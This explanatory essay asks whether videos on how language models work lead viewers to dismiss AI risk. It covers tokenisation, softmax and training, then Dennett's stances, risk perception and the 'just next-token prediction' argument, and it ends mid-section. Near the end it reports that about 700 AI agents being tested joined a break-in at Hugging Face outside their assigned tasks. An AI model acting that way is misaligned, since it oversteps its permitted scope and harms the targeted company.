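# Does explaining how language models work lead viewers to dismiss AI risk?

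## What do the videos explain, and what is the disagreement?

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that learns from a very large amount of text and then produces new text piece by piece. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, videos explaining how these programs work have found a large audience. They describe how the program turns words into numbers, multiplies them by huge tables of other numbers, and predicts what comes next. People who worry about AI disagree about how these videos affect viewers.

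Some people think the videos make viewers complacent. They argue that once viewers learn that ChatGPT guesses the next word using multiplication, warnings that AI could do enormous harm start to sound silly, because it's just autocomplete. This is the dismissal claim. Others expect that viewers who follow the explanation to its end will learn that nobody wrote the rules a trained model follows and that researchers understand little of them, which should make viewers more careful. This is the opacity claim. Both claims are about viewers, so facts about the technology can't settle either one, and both could be true of different viewers or different videos.

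Some critics think they see explanations of AI leading people to dismiss its risks. In 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper complained, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, that newspapers love to describe AI as a program that guesses words. If that were the whole truth, she wrote, it would be a good reason to dismiss both Silicon Valley's hype and the warnings about AI acting against human interests. But she was criticizing journalism, and videos that explain the arithmetic inside the models might have the same effect or a different one.

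Grant Sanderson and Andrej Karpathy are two examples of people who make these videos. Sanderson runs 3Blue1Brown, a YouTube channel of animated mathematics. It had over 6 million subscribers by April 2024, according to *11th April 2024*, a blog entry that recommends one of the videos (Willison, 2024). Karpathy, who used to work at OpenAI and Tesla, released a video of about three hours in February 2025. The Decoder's *Want to understand ChatGPT?* recommended it as possibly the clearest explanation yet.

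### From text to the next token

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Karpathy (2025), in *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, shows that OpenAI's GPT-4 has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. The text "hello world" becomes two tokens, one for each word. Without the space there are still two, but they are "h" and "elloworld". This happens because engineers build the vocabulary with an algorithm that repeatedly finds neighbouring symbols that often occur together and merges them into a new symbol.

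Next, the program looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a long list of numbers, called a vector. Sanderson (2024), in *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, uses GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, as the example. Its table has 50,257 tokens with 12,288 numbers each, or 617,558,016 numbers in total. Each is a weight, a number that training adjusts and that helps determine what the model does. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights in all. At this stage, the word "bank" gets the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans.

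The vectors then pass through many layers, which fix that problem. In an attention layer, each vector changes according to the vectors around it, so that "bank" near "river" shifts towards the meaning of a riverbank. In the layers between, the program applies the same operation to each vector separately. Almost all the arithmetic in both kinds of layer is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of weights, and multiplying a vector by it produces a new vector whose entries are weighted sums of the old ones. Sanderson describes the whole computation as "a giant pile of matrix multiplications". Karpathy shows a small formula of this type and calls the mathematics "not very scary".

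After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be any size, positive or negative, so the program converts them into probabilities with a rule called softmax:

probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

where e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 4 for "mat", 2 for "sofa" and 1 for "moon". Raising e to those powers gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives about 84 percent for "mat", 11 percent for "sofa" and 4 percent for "moon" (the missing point is rounding).

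The program now draws a token at random in those proportions. It would write "mat" about 84 times in a hundred and "moon" about four. Engineers can make the output more or less varied by dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the rule. At a temperature of 2, the same three scores give roughly 63, 23 and 14 percent. Near zero, the program picks "mat" almost every time. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

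Then the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson, 2024) explains that a company turns this prediction loop into a chatbot by writing the opening of a script about a user and a helpful AI assistant, inserting what the user typed, and letting the model keep predicting the assistant's lines. The weights stay fixed throughout. Karpathy stresses that a person talking to ChatGPT is talking to a set of numbers that OpenAI finished adjusting months before.

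### Where the weights come from

Training, rather than engineers, sets a model's weights. They begin as random numbers, so at first the model produces gibberish. In pretraining, a program feeds the model a passage from an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token a little more likely. In Karpathy's illustration, one adjustment raises the probability of the correct token, " Post", from 3 percent to 4 and lowers that of " Case" from 2 percent to 1. After trillions of examples, the model begins to make sensible predictions about text that was not in the collection. Sanderson says that someone doing a billion additions and multiplications every second would need well over 100 million years to train one of the largest models.

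A model fresh from pretraining is a poor assistant. Piper installed an untuned version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and typed in "who was the president in 1880". The model continued with invented political history, since a fragment like that on the internet is often followed by more prose rather than a name. Post-training is the further training that turns such a model into one that answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods. Developers train the model on data chosen for a particular use. They also have people rate its outputs, and adjust the weights towards what the raters prefer. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, they reward correct answers directly. They also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and connect them to web browsers, memory and other tools so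 that they can act on a computer as well as write text.

Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computation when a model is run. Popular accounts give more attention to next-word prediction. Understanding AI's *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, written in 2023, observed that most people who had heard anything about these models had heard that they "predict the next word", and that the explanation tended to stop there. Sanderson's short video also covers human feedback, which he calls just as important as pretraining, but it spends far more time on matrices and the prediction of internet text.

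Piper thinks post-training turns the model into something other than a next-token predictor, and credits post-training with almost all the intelligent behaviour that users see. One of her readers objected that every language model at every stage predicts the next token, and that later training only shifts the probabilities. They are partly addressing different points. The reader is right that the model still generates text by scoring possible next tokens, turning the scores into probabilities and drawing one. Piper is right that the model is no longer tuned to produce the most likely continuation of a web page, because developers have adjusted its weights to favour answers that people approve of and solutions that pass a check. A viewer who knows only about pretraining will misunderstand what the model is predicting.

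### What "how it works" can mean

A viewer of one of these videos may fairly say "now I know how ChatGPT works". They mostly know the architecture, the fixed sequence of operations that turns tokens into probabilities. People designed every step of it, and the steps are simple enough to animate. The viewer may also know the training procedure, the rule by which a program adjusts the weights. The principle behind it is also public, although Bengio and colleagues note that companies disclose little about how they develop their most advanced models.

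Neither of these is the computation that the trained weights carry out. A current chatbot, asked who was US president in 1880, will answer Rutherford B. Hayes. Something in its billions of weights produces that answer, but knowing that the program multiplies matrices does not tell us what it is. Sanderson says at the end of his short video that researchers design the framework but the behaviour emerges from training, which makes it very hard to say why a model makes the predictions it does. Bengio and colleagues write that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood", and interpretability researchers are trying to explain them.

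A language model's architecture alone doesn't determine what it computes. GPT-3 has the same architecture on the first day of training, when its weights are random, as on the last day, and it runs the same loop of operations. But it writes gibberish on the first day and paragraphs on the last. The architecture and the loop can't explain that difference, and they are most of what a mechanics video shows.

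On the dismissal claim, a viewer learns the architecture and takes it for an account of everything the model does. Scott Alexander makes a related complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, where he calls too much emphasis on next-token prediction "a confusion of levels". On the opacity claim, the viewer sees that the architecture leaves the trained computation unexplained, and finds that unsettling. Which reaction a viewer has may depend on small choices of wording. Sanderson calls a language model "a sophisticated mathematical function". An online retelling of his lesson, *Large Language Models Explained Briefly*, changes this to "just a mathematical function" and concludes that a model is "a predictive text engine", though it keeps all the mechanics and the remark about how hard it is to understand a model's behaviour. Other teachers use deflating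 language from the start. In *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, the first lesson of an online course, Bergstrom and West tell students that language models are fundamentally "autocomplete systems", though vastly more powerful than the one on a phone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also starts from next-word prediction in *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, but warns that the full story is more complex.

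### Less afraid of what?

"AI risk" covers at least two worries, and a video could increase one while reducing the other. Reliability risk is harm from trusting a model's wrong or misleading answers. Bengio and colleagues list invented information, flawed code and bad advice as examples. Catastrophic risk is large-scale harm from capable AI, either because people misuse it, for example to build biological weapons, or because the systems act against human interests. Bengio and colleagues call the second possibility "loss of control", meaning that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts consider human extinction a plausible result, while others consider such outcomes implausible.

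A viewer who has just watched the program draw "moon" with a probability of 4 percent has seen that nothing in the loop checks whether a sentence is true. That is a good reason to double-check a chatbot's medical advice. But the idea that the program only guesses words may also persuade this viewer that talk of AI escaping human control is science fiction. A survey that asks only "how worried are you about AI?" might then find no change, because the viewer has become more worried about reliability and less worried about catastrophe.

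Some people deliberately combine the two attitudes. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay about the alarm that followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026, says the risks of AI "are very real" and lists junk content, lost jobs and the power of the technology companies, among others. It treats extinction as a myth that serves the industry. But it does not belong wholly to one side, because it accepts that malign people might use AI to wreak havoc or, with difficulty, to help make bioweapons, which is catastrophic risk by the definition above. The line between catastrophic risk and reliability is also blurry, because an AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools and able to act with little supervision, can do damage through a simple mistake before anyone has time to step in.

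### The links in the dismissal claim

The dismissal claim has three steps. Watching the video changes what viewers think a model is, which changes what they think it can do, which changes how dangerous they think it is. Each step is a factual claim about viewers that researchers can test separately, and if any step is false, the dismissal claim fails, at least in this form.

A video may not change how viewers think of language models, because they may already think of them the way it describes. If "it predicts the next word" was common knowledge among interested people by 2023, a video in 2026 may only add detail. People who choose to watch three hours on tokens and weights are also unlikely to be a random sample, so their scepticism is weak evidence that the video caused it. A fair test has to ask the same questions of similar people who did not watch, or assign people to watch.

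Viewers' experience of using AI may shape their beliefs about its abilities more than the videos' picture of how it works. Piper's impression is that how seriously people take AI depends above all on whether their daily work has led them to use it. She had Claude repairing a video game in one window while she wrote her column in another. If she is right, viewers who have watched a model do something difficult will not dismiss that ability because the model works one token at a time. But Piper's evidence comes from her own circle, and people who have only asked a chatbot for recipes may well judge its abilities by the explanation.

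Beliefs about ability need not determine beliefs about danger either. A viewer can think models are very able and still trust their makers to control them, or think they are rather stupid and fear what happens when a hospital relies on one. For this last step, the opacity claim instead needs viewers to believe that nobody can say in advance what a trained model will do. That belief could make viewers more careful without raising their estimate of the model's abilities, so a study that measured only perceived ability would miss the effect.

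## Why might understanding a machine make it seem harmless?

In *ELIZA* (1966), the paper that introduced one of the first chatbots, MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described something like the dismissal claim. Once somebody explains a program's inner workings plainly enough, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to do the same with ELIZA.

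ELIZA used short rules to imitate a psychotherapist in typed conversation. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and tried the patterns attached to it. One pattern for "you" was any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". "It seems that you hate me" fits this pattern, so the program put "hate" into a stock phrase and typed "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it typed a remark that would suit almost anything or reused something from earlier in the conversation. Weizenbaum chose therapy because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant about them.

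An observer who has read ELIZA's rules is right to be unimpressed, because they have seen how the whole program works and could have written it themselves. A viewer who thinks the same about ChatGPT after watching an explainer video is right only about the loop that the video shows, because nobody wrote the model's weights.

Even with ELIZA, knowing what the program was didn't always stop people from becoming involved with it. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months and, he thought, surely knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The Open University quotes the story, and the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) traces it to his 1976 book, where he described his shock at how deeply users became involved. But she may never have studied the program's rules, and wanting privacy with a program is different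 from thinking it clever, let alone dangerous.

### The AI effect

Weizenbaum's observer changes his mind because he has seen an explanation. People may also stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence simply because a machine has done it, a habit known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed the idea around 1970 as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Tesler notes in his *CV* that the popular version misquotes him by making the remark about *artificial* intelligence. He was commenting on people, many of whom define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence.

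Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of early AI, saw the same habit in the field's critics. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, quotes her observation that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, a chorus answered "but that's not thinking". He suggests that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they struggle to imagine one without the other. Because they are sure that the machine isn't self-aware, they deny that it is intelligent. His argument is philosophical, and his main examples are academic critics who belittled AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. He didn't measure what ordinary people think.

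If the AI effect is real, it weakens the case against the videos. Someone prone to it would dismiss ChatGPT's essays after seeing a few of them, whether or not they had watched a video about matrices. The video might only give them better words for an opinion they already had, such as "it's just matrix multiplication" instead of "that's not thinking".

### A description with no goals in it

Viewers can decide that a program isn't intelligent without deciding that it is harmless. The vocabulary of the videos may help lead them from the first conclusion to the second, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work explains why. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett imagined playing against a chess computer and described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting its next move.

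From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the electricity through the circuits. This would work in principle but take an absurd amount of work. In practice, people use this stance mostly for breakdowns, such as predicting that nothing will happen because the computer isn't plugged in.

From the design stance, the player predicts what the machine will do using knowledge of how it is meant to function, and assumes that every part does its job. Most people use this method to predict that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin. Dennett's examples of parts range in size from "strategy-generators" in a chess program to multipliers and dividers to transistors.

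From the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as a rational opponent with certain information and goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and works out its best move given that information and those goals.

Only the intentional stance describes a machine in terms of its goals. The design stance can describe the purpose of a part, such as multiplying numbers, but that is different from a goal the machine pursues. A video about how a language model works describes it mostly at the design level, so a viewer can follow every operation from token to probability without needing the idea of a goal. Warnings about loss of control, however, describe systems that pursue goals or deceive the people overseeing them. A viewer who has just watched an explanation that seems complete and never mentions goals might conclude that the warnings are about something that isn't there.

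Dennett thought a person could describe the same chess computer from the physical, design or intentional stance and switch between them without contradiction, taking the intentional stance to play against it and the physical stance to repair it. By 1971, he wrote, the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so a player's best hope was to ask what a good move would be. A player could refuse to talk about the computer's goals, but would then have to "accept its checkmates". Dennett didn't claim that the computer really had beliefs and desires, and he thought doubts about this were beside the point because ascribing them gave good predictions.

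Dennett was writing about what makes a good prediction, and didn't study whether learning one description makes people forget another. Researchers have since tested this in an experiment based on his stances. His argument also covers only part of catastrophic risk. When someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, the goals are that person's, so seeing no goals in the model's arithmetic is no reason for a viewer to feel safer.

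### Familiarity and dread

The videos might also lower worry by making AI familiar. From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people, including students and members of the League of Women Voters, to rate hazards on qualities such as how well they knew the risk and whether they could control it. Most of these qualities fell into two clusters. Slovic called one "dread", the feeling that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. He called the other "unknown", which describes hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. People rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on almost all the undesirable qualities. They rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more familiar, less dreadful and less risky.

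AI catastrophe scores high on both clusters because the technology is new, few people can observe what happens inside it, and the harm lies in the future and might be impossible to stop. A video explaining how language models work directly addresses the "unknown" cluster by replacing something mysterious with tables of numbers and a worked example. If unfamiliarity makes a hazard seem riskier, viewers should come away less worried.

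However, dread seems to matter much more than unfamiliarity. Across 30 hazards, Slovic's group could predict almost perfectly how risky people thought each one was from how much they dreaded it and how likely an accident was to kill. That leaves little for unfamiliarity to explain. A viewer can know exactly how a model gets to "mat" and still dread machines that nobody can control. For the prediction to hold, the video would also have to make AI seem more controllable, and Sanderson's closing remark about how hard it is to say why a model makes its predictions could easily make it seem less so.

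Slovic was also comparing different hazards. X-rays differ from nuclear power in many ways besides familiarity, so the comparison can't show how one person's worry changes when a lesson makes one hazard more familiar.

### Feeling that one understands

All of this assumes that the viewer has understood something, but viewers may only think they have. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people easily overestimate how thoroughly they can explain how things work. They called this error the illusion of explanatory depth.

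*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil tested people's judgments of their own understanding. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, tried a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their scores were lower. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

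People can overestimate how well they understand a machine partly because "how does this work?" can be a question about either its use or its mechanism. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that people may answer the easier question about use when they judge whether they know the mechanism. Somebody who gets good emails out of ChatGPT every day may therefore feel that they know how it works before watching any video. The finding in the paper's title suggests that talk of mechanism can make people feel they understand less, which complicates the claim that explaining language models leads viewers to dismiss AI risk.

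Videos easily give viewers a feeling of understanding. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, randomly assigned 149 physics learners to watch one of two videos about force, matched for length and clarity. One was correct, and the other taught common mistakes, such as the idea that a moving object stores force. Learners who saw the wrong video picked up more misconceptions and learned less physics, but believed just as firmly that they had understood as those who saw the correct one. The researchers had expected the wrong video to produce a stronger belief. They used a convenience sample, and the learners knew little physics to begin with.

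The good mechanics videos are incomplete rather than wrong in this way, but with them too, a viewer's sense of having understood is a poor guide to what they have learned. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer also counted the belief that one needs no further teaching as part of the illusion. This may matter most for AI, because a viewer who feels they have learned enough once they understand the matrices won't look for research on what the weights compute. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) adds that trust in an authority could deepen the illusion if people mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. Karpathy's career at OpenAI and Tesla would be a natural reason for such trust.

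Technical words can have a similar effect. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. In one, people rated explanations on several topics, including why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. A circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light", and the jargon version was "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". Across the topics, replacing plain words with jargon raised the average satisfaction rating of circular explanations by 0.40, from 2.81, but lowered ratings of how comprehensible they were by 0.48.

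Jargon made only circular explanations more satisfying. When an explanation already gave each step between cause and effect, adding jargon made no clear difference, and replacing plain words with jargon made it less satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo think readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume the technical term fills it. Invented words, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis", had the same effect, so readers can't have been learning anything from the terms themselves.

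Whether a mechanics video resembles the circular explanation or the full one depends on what the viewer takes it to explain. Sanderson's lesson is close to a complete account of how a program gets from text to probabilities. But "it multiplies matrices to predict the next token" is a nearly circular explanation of why ChatGPT can repair a video game, since it amounts to saying that the model computes its output. Terms like "attention layer" and "softmax" could then keep viewers from noticing how little has been explained, though this extrapolates from evidence about candy.

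A false sense of understanding also doesn't necessarily make people calmer. Someone who wrongly thinks they understand language models can be overconfident that AI is harmless or that it will kill everyone. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made people more willing to defer to experts, and some AI experts are frightened. The illusion leads viewers to dismiss the risk only if they also think the thing they believe they understand is simple, as Weizenbaum's observer does.

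### When people have to explain it themselves

The same research suggests that asking people to write their own explanations can weaken the illusion. When Cruz and Lombrozo did this, satisfaction with the circular jargon versions fell by 0.42. Only 22 percent of the good explanations that people wrote after reading jargon contained any jargon. Meyers et al. (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that trying to explain one thing can expose the illusion about something unrelated.

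In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested whether explaining how a policy works changes people's opinions of it. They had 198 Americans rate their understanding of policies such as a flat tax or a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, then explain step by step how two of them would work. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale. Among those who gave their opinions both before and after, the average distance from the neutral midpoint shrank from 1.41 to 1.28. In a second experiment, people who listed reasons for their position, instead of explaining how the policy would work, did not become more moderate.

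Applied to AI, this leads to the opposite prediction from the dismissal claim. A confident viewer who is asked to explain how a model that multiplies matrices comes up with Rutherford B. Hayes should get stuck and become less sure that "it's just autocomplete." Trying to explain it should also make someone certain of doom less sure, so the effect would be more doubt rather than more worry.

The part about opinions has not held up well, though. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, closely repeated the work in three preregistered experiments and did not find that opinions became more moderate. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists another failed attempt from 2023. A viewer who gets stuck on President Hayes may well admit to understanding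 less than they thought without changing their beliefs about AI risk.

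## Does "it only predicts the next token" show that a model is safe?

People who fear that videos about how language models work make viewers complacent assume that those viewers are wrong to worry less. But their reaction would be justified if the way the models work showed that they are harmless, so it matters whether that reasoning is sound.

Three philosophers, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, describe where the reasoning leads. If everyone believed that AI systems, including future ones, just predict the next token, they write, it would be hard to see why anyone should think of them as an existential threat. They don't spell out the steps in between, which might go like this:

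1. A language model only predicts the next token.
2. Something that only predicts the next token cannot plan, want or understand anything.
3. Only something that can plan, want or understand is dangerous.
4. So language models are not dangerous.

The conclusion does follow from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### What a model predicts

The first premise could be about a model's output, the goal of its training, or the computation that produces the output. It is true of the output, with or without post-training. Mathematicians still learn it this way. For example, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a language model as a machine that predicts the next token.

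Writing one token at a time does not limit what a program can write. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. Suppose a program opens with "The" half the time, follows "The" with "cat" a tenth of the time, and follows "The cat" with "sat" a fifth of the time. It will write "The cat sat" with a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. A program that picked whole three-word texts, and picked this one with a probability of 0.01, would write it just as often. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states the general rule that repeatedly predicting the next token is statistically equivalent to generating the full document.

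The same paper proves that if a test can tell a model's passages from real ones, the model's next-token predictions can be improved. Such a test might check whether the murderer's name changes partway through a detective story. A model that predicted the next token as well as possible would therefore write longer passages that no such test could tell from real ones. The proof is about matching the training text, though, and doesn't show that any real model gets close.

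"It predicts the next token" describes the goal of training less well. Tyler Austin Harper's June 2025 article in The Atlantic, *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, calls language models "impressive probability gadgets" that write by making informed guesses about the next word, not by thinking (quoted in jsr6720's blog post *ai and the man behind the curtain*). Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument that this is false of ChatGPT because of post-training. Her untuned copy of GPT-2 had invented some political history in response to the question about the president in 1880. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it treated the instruction as more text to continue and produced a story about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. Claude did write a poem, if a clumsy one, although the internet can contain very few examples of anyone asking for history in iambic pentameter and getting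 it.

Her comparison changes two things, because GPT-2 is tiny as well as untuned. She admits that it is a very weak text predictor. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that larger models can do much more before any post-training. If someone gives a model such as GPT-3 a few English sentences with their French translations, then a new English sentence, it will tend to supply the French, because that continues the pattern. Post-training makes models much better at responding to a plain request.

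This supports the reader who objected to Piper's column and argued that almost all the information in a model is already there after pretraining. The reader and Piper could both be nearly right if pretraining supplies most of what a model knows and post-training gets it to use that knowledge when asked. But the reader's "almost all" may be getting less true, since recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training.

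Piper also points out that a chatbot can write surprising sentences on request, which would be odd if it could only produce the most likely next token. A defender of the first premise can fairly reply that surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for surprising text. But this reply makes the premise much less reassuring, because a program that always found a good continuation of any instruction could do whatever people can ask for in text.

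Grzankowski and colleagues challenge the premise differently, by arguing that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. People also use WD-40, a spray for displacing water from machine parts, as a lubricant, but the philosophers think it is still just a water displacer because the manufacturer never reworked it to be a lubricant. Developers do rework language models to answer questions and give advice, so a chatbot is like Play-Doh. This is a better argument about what to call a chatbot than about what it can do, because WD-40 can loosen a stuck bolt even if its function is only to displace water.

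A model's output and training goal don't show what it computes to produce its probabilities. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that description can't explain why the first might be very good on the pitchers of the 1970s and hopeless on whisking an egg. Of the three readings of the first premise, the one about what the model computes matters most for safety and has the least support.

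### Planning, wanting and understanding

Even if the first premise were true in every sense, the second would need its own evidence. People often skip that evidence by arguing that a system can't have some mental ability because what it does can also be described in plainer terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction. Millière and Buckner call this the Redescription Fallacy. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

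They allow that such an argument can be valid if there is evidence that a system of that kind is inherently incapable of the thing in question. ELIZA's short rules are such evidence, since none of them could work out a chess move. Nobody can infer a similar limit from the loop that produces ChatGPT's tokens. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote as a proponent of the "just next token" view, calls next-token prediction an engineering fact about these models, but finds it noteworthy that this is enough to solve reasoning problems they haven't seen before. He accepts the argument's first premise and gives a reason to doubt the second.

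Scott Alexander argues in an Astral Codex Ten essay that the goal of training is a poor guide to what a trained system does. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, yet someone solving a maths problem is thinking about maths, not about sex or how the right answer leads to good grades, a good job, money and children. A monk can use a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction to choose celibacy. In the same way, Alexander argues, developers can adjust a model's weights to improve its token predictions and end up with something that doesn't work by guessing at words.

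Alexander also compares language models to the brain. Under the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. A child learns addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If the theory is right, people are predictors too, and we don't usually take that as proof that they can't think. He considers this the closer match to token prediction, and treats the AI company as the counterpart of evolution. But this comparison, unlike the one with evolution, depends on a theory of the brain that might be wrong.

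The comparisons show that a simple training goal can produce complicated abilities, but not that any particular model thinks. Finding out whether training has produced such abilities requires looking inside the model, as interpretability researchers did when they studied how Claude predicts line breaks. The monk example also gives reason to doubt that token prediction will keep models harmless. He ended up doing something that the process that shaped him never favoured, so knowing what developers trained a model to do may not be enough to predict what it will do in a situation unlike its training.

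Sceptics have a stronger argument than redescription, which is that good answers alone don't prove intelligence. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored answer to every question a judge might ask. It would pass for a person, but philosophers generally agree that it wouldn't be intelligent, because it only looks things up. Language models can reproduce long stretches of their training text, and neural networks have memorised random labels for millions of items. Millière and Buckner therefore start by assuming that a model is only looking things up, and ask what evidence there is against this.

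Some of the evidence comes from tests such as SCAN. A network learns from commands paired with actions, such as "jump twice" with "JUMP JUMP", and then has to produce the actions for new combinations of commands, some of them longer than any in its training. A table of stored answers would fail. Early networks did badly on these tests, but later ones, with changes to their design or training data, have had good to perfect scores. The results show that networks specially prepared for an artificial task can recombine what they have learned, but they don't show that any given answer from ChatGPT came about this way.

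Whether a model can plan depends partly on the software around it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes how a next-token predictor can carry out a series of actions. Other software runs any command the model writes, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. The model might write a database query, receive the records, and write a second query based on them. Each step is next-token prediction, but the loop as a whole makes decisions and adjusts to what happens. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected OpenAI's Codex model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models, but a question about a gene's location is easier for a program that can look it up.

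Piper saw this kind of loop while Claude was changing a video game for her. She told it that the game had crashed and that there was a screenshot on her desktop. It found the image, read the error message and changed the code, and the game worked. The reader who objected to her column had a worse experience. They asked Claude to add a major feature to a project, caught several bugs immediately, spent a long time on subtler ones, and thought that at best it had saved them no time. Two anecdotes aren't enough to judge how well models plan. But the model attempted a job with many steps in both cases, so Piper and the reader disagree about how well it does such work.

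It is much harder to say whether a model wants anything. Lin thinks that current models have substantial abilities but no unified beliefs or intentions, and that people should be careful with words like "desire". In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues go further and call the whole discussion of large models as intelligent agents misconceived. They compare the models to writing, print and internet search, which let people use information that others have gathered. They may be right that today's models don't want anything. But their argument is based on what models do for people, so it would apply equally to models that wrote whole paragraphs at once instead of predicting one token at a time.

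Harper made a more sweeping claim about understanding, that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything at all. The "do not" could be true, depending on what understanding means. The "cannot" and "will not" cover every future model of this type, so they need the evidence of inherent incapacity that Millière and Buckner ask for. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) object that there are many kinds of understanding. They think engineers build language models to acquire one of them, an understanding of the structure of language. Someone could agree with them and still insist that a model has never understood "door" as well as a child who has walked through one, but the model's instructions for picking a lock might still work.

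### Does harm require understanding?

A chess program is a counterexample to most of the third premise. It doesn't understand what a king is or care whether it loses, but it beats almost everyone who plays against it by comparing possible moves and picking one that scores well.

Chess programs are harmless because they can only move pieces on a board, not because they lack understanding. Suppose somebody connected a similar program to a power grid and had it play a game in which each move switched a substation on or off and blackouts scored points. A good enough program would cause blackouts without understanding electricity. The danger would depend on how well it played and what people had connected it to.

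Someone could defend the third premise by shortening it to say that only things that can plan are dangerous. Planning here could mean just comparing sequences of moves, as a chess program does. But then the second premise is true only if a next-token predictor can't plan even in this sense, and a model run in a loop with tools seems to do at least that much.

Even the shortened premise is false if "dangerous" includes harm that people cause with a model or by trusting one. Someone who makes a weapon with a chatbot's help has their own goals, and an unreliable model can cause harm that nobody intends. Lin mentions a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable for misinformation from its chatbot, and an American one in which lawyers cited court cases that AI had invented. He argues that treating models as mere parrots understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse.

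METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which was not part of their assigned tasks. The break-in happened whether or not those agents wanted or understood anything.

### What the sceptics get right

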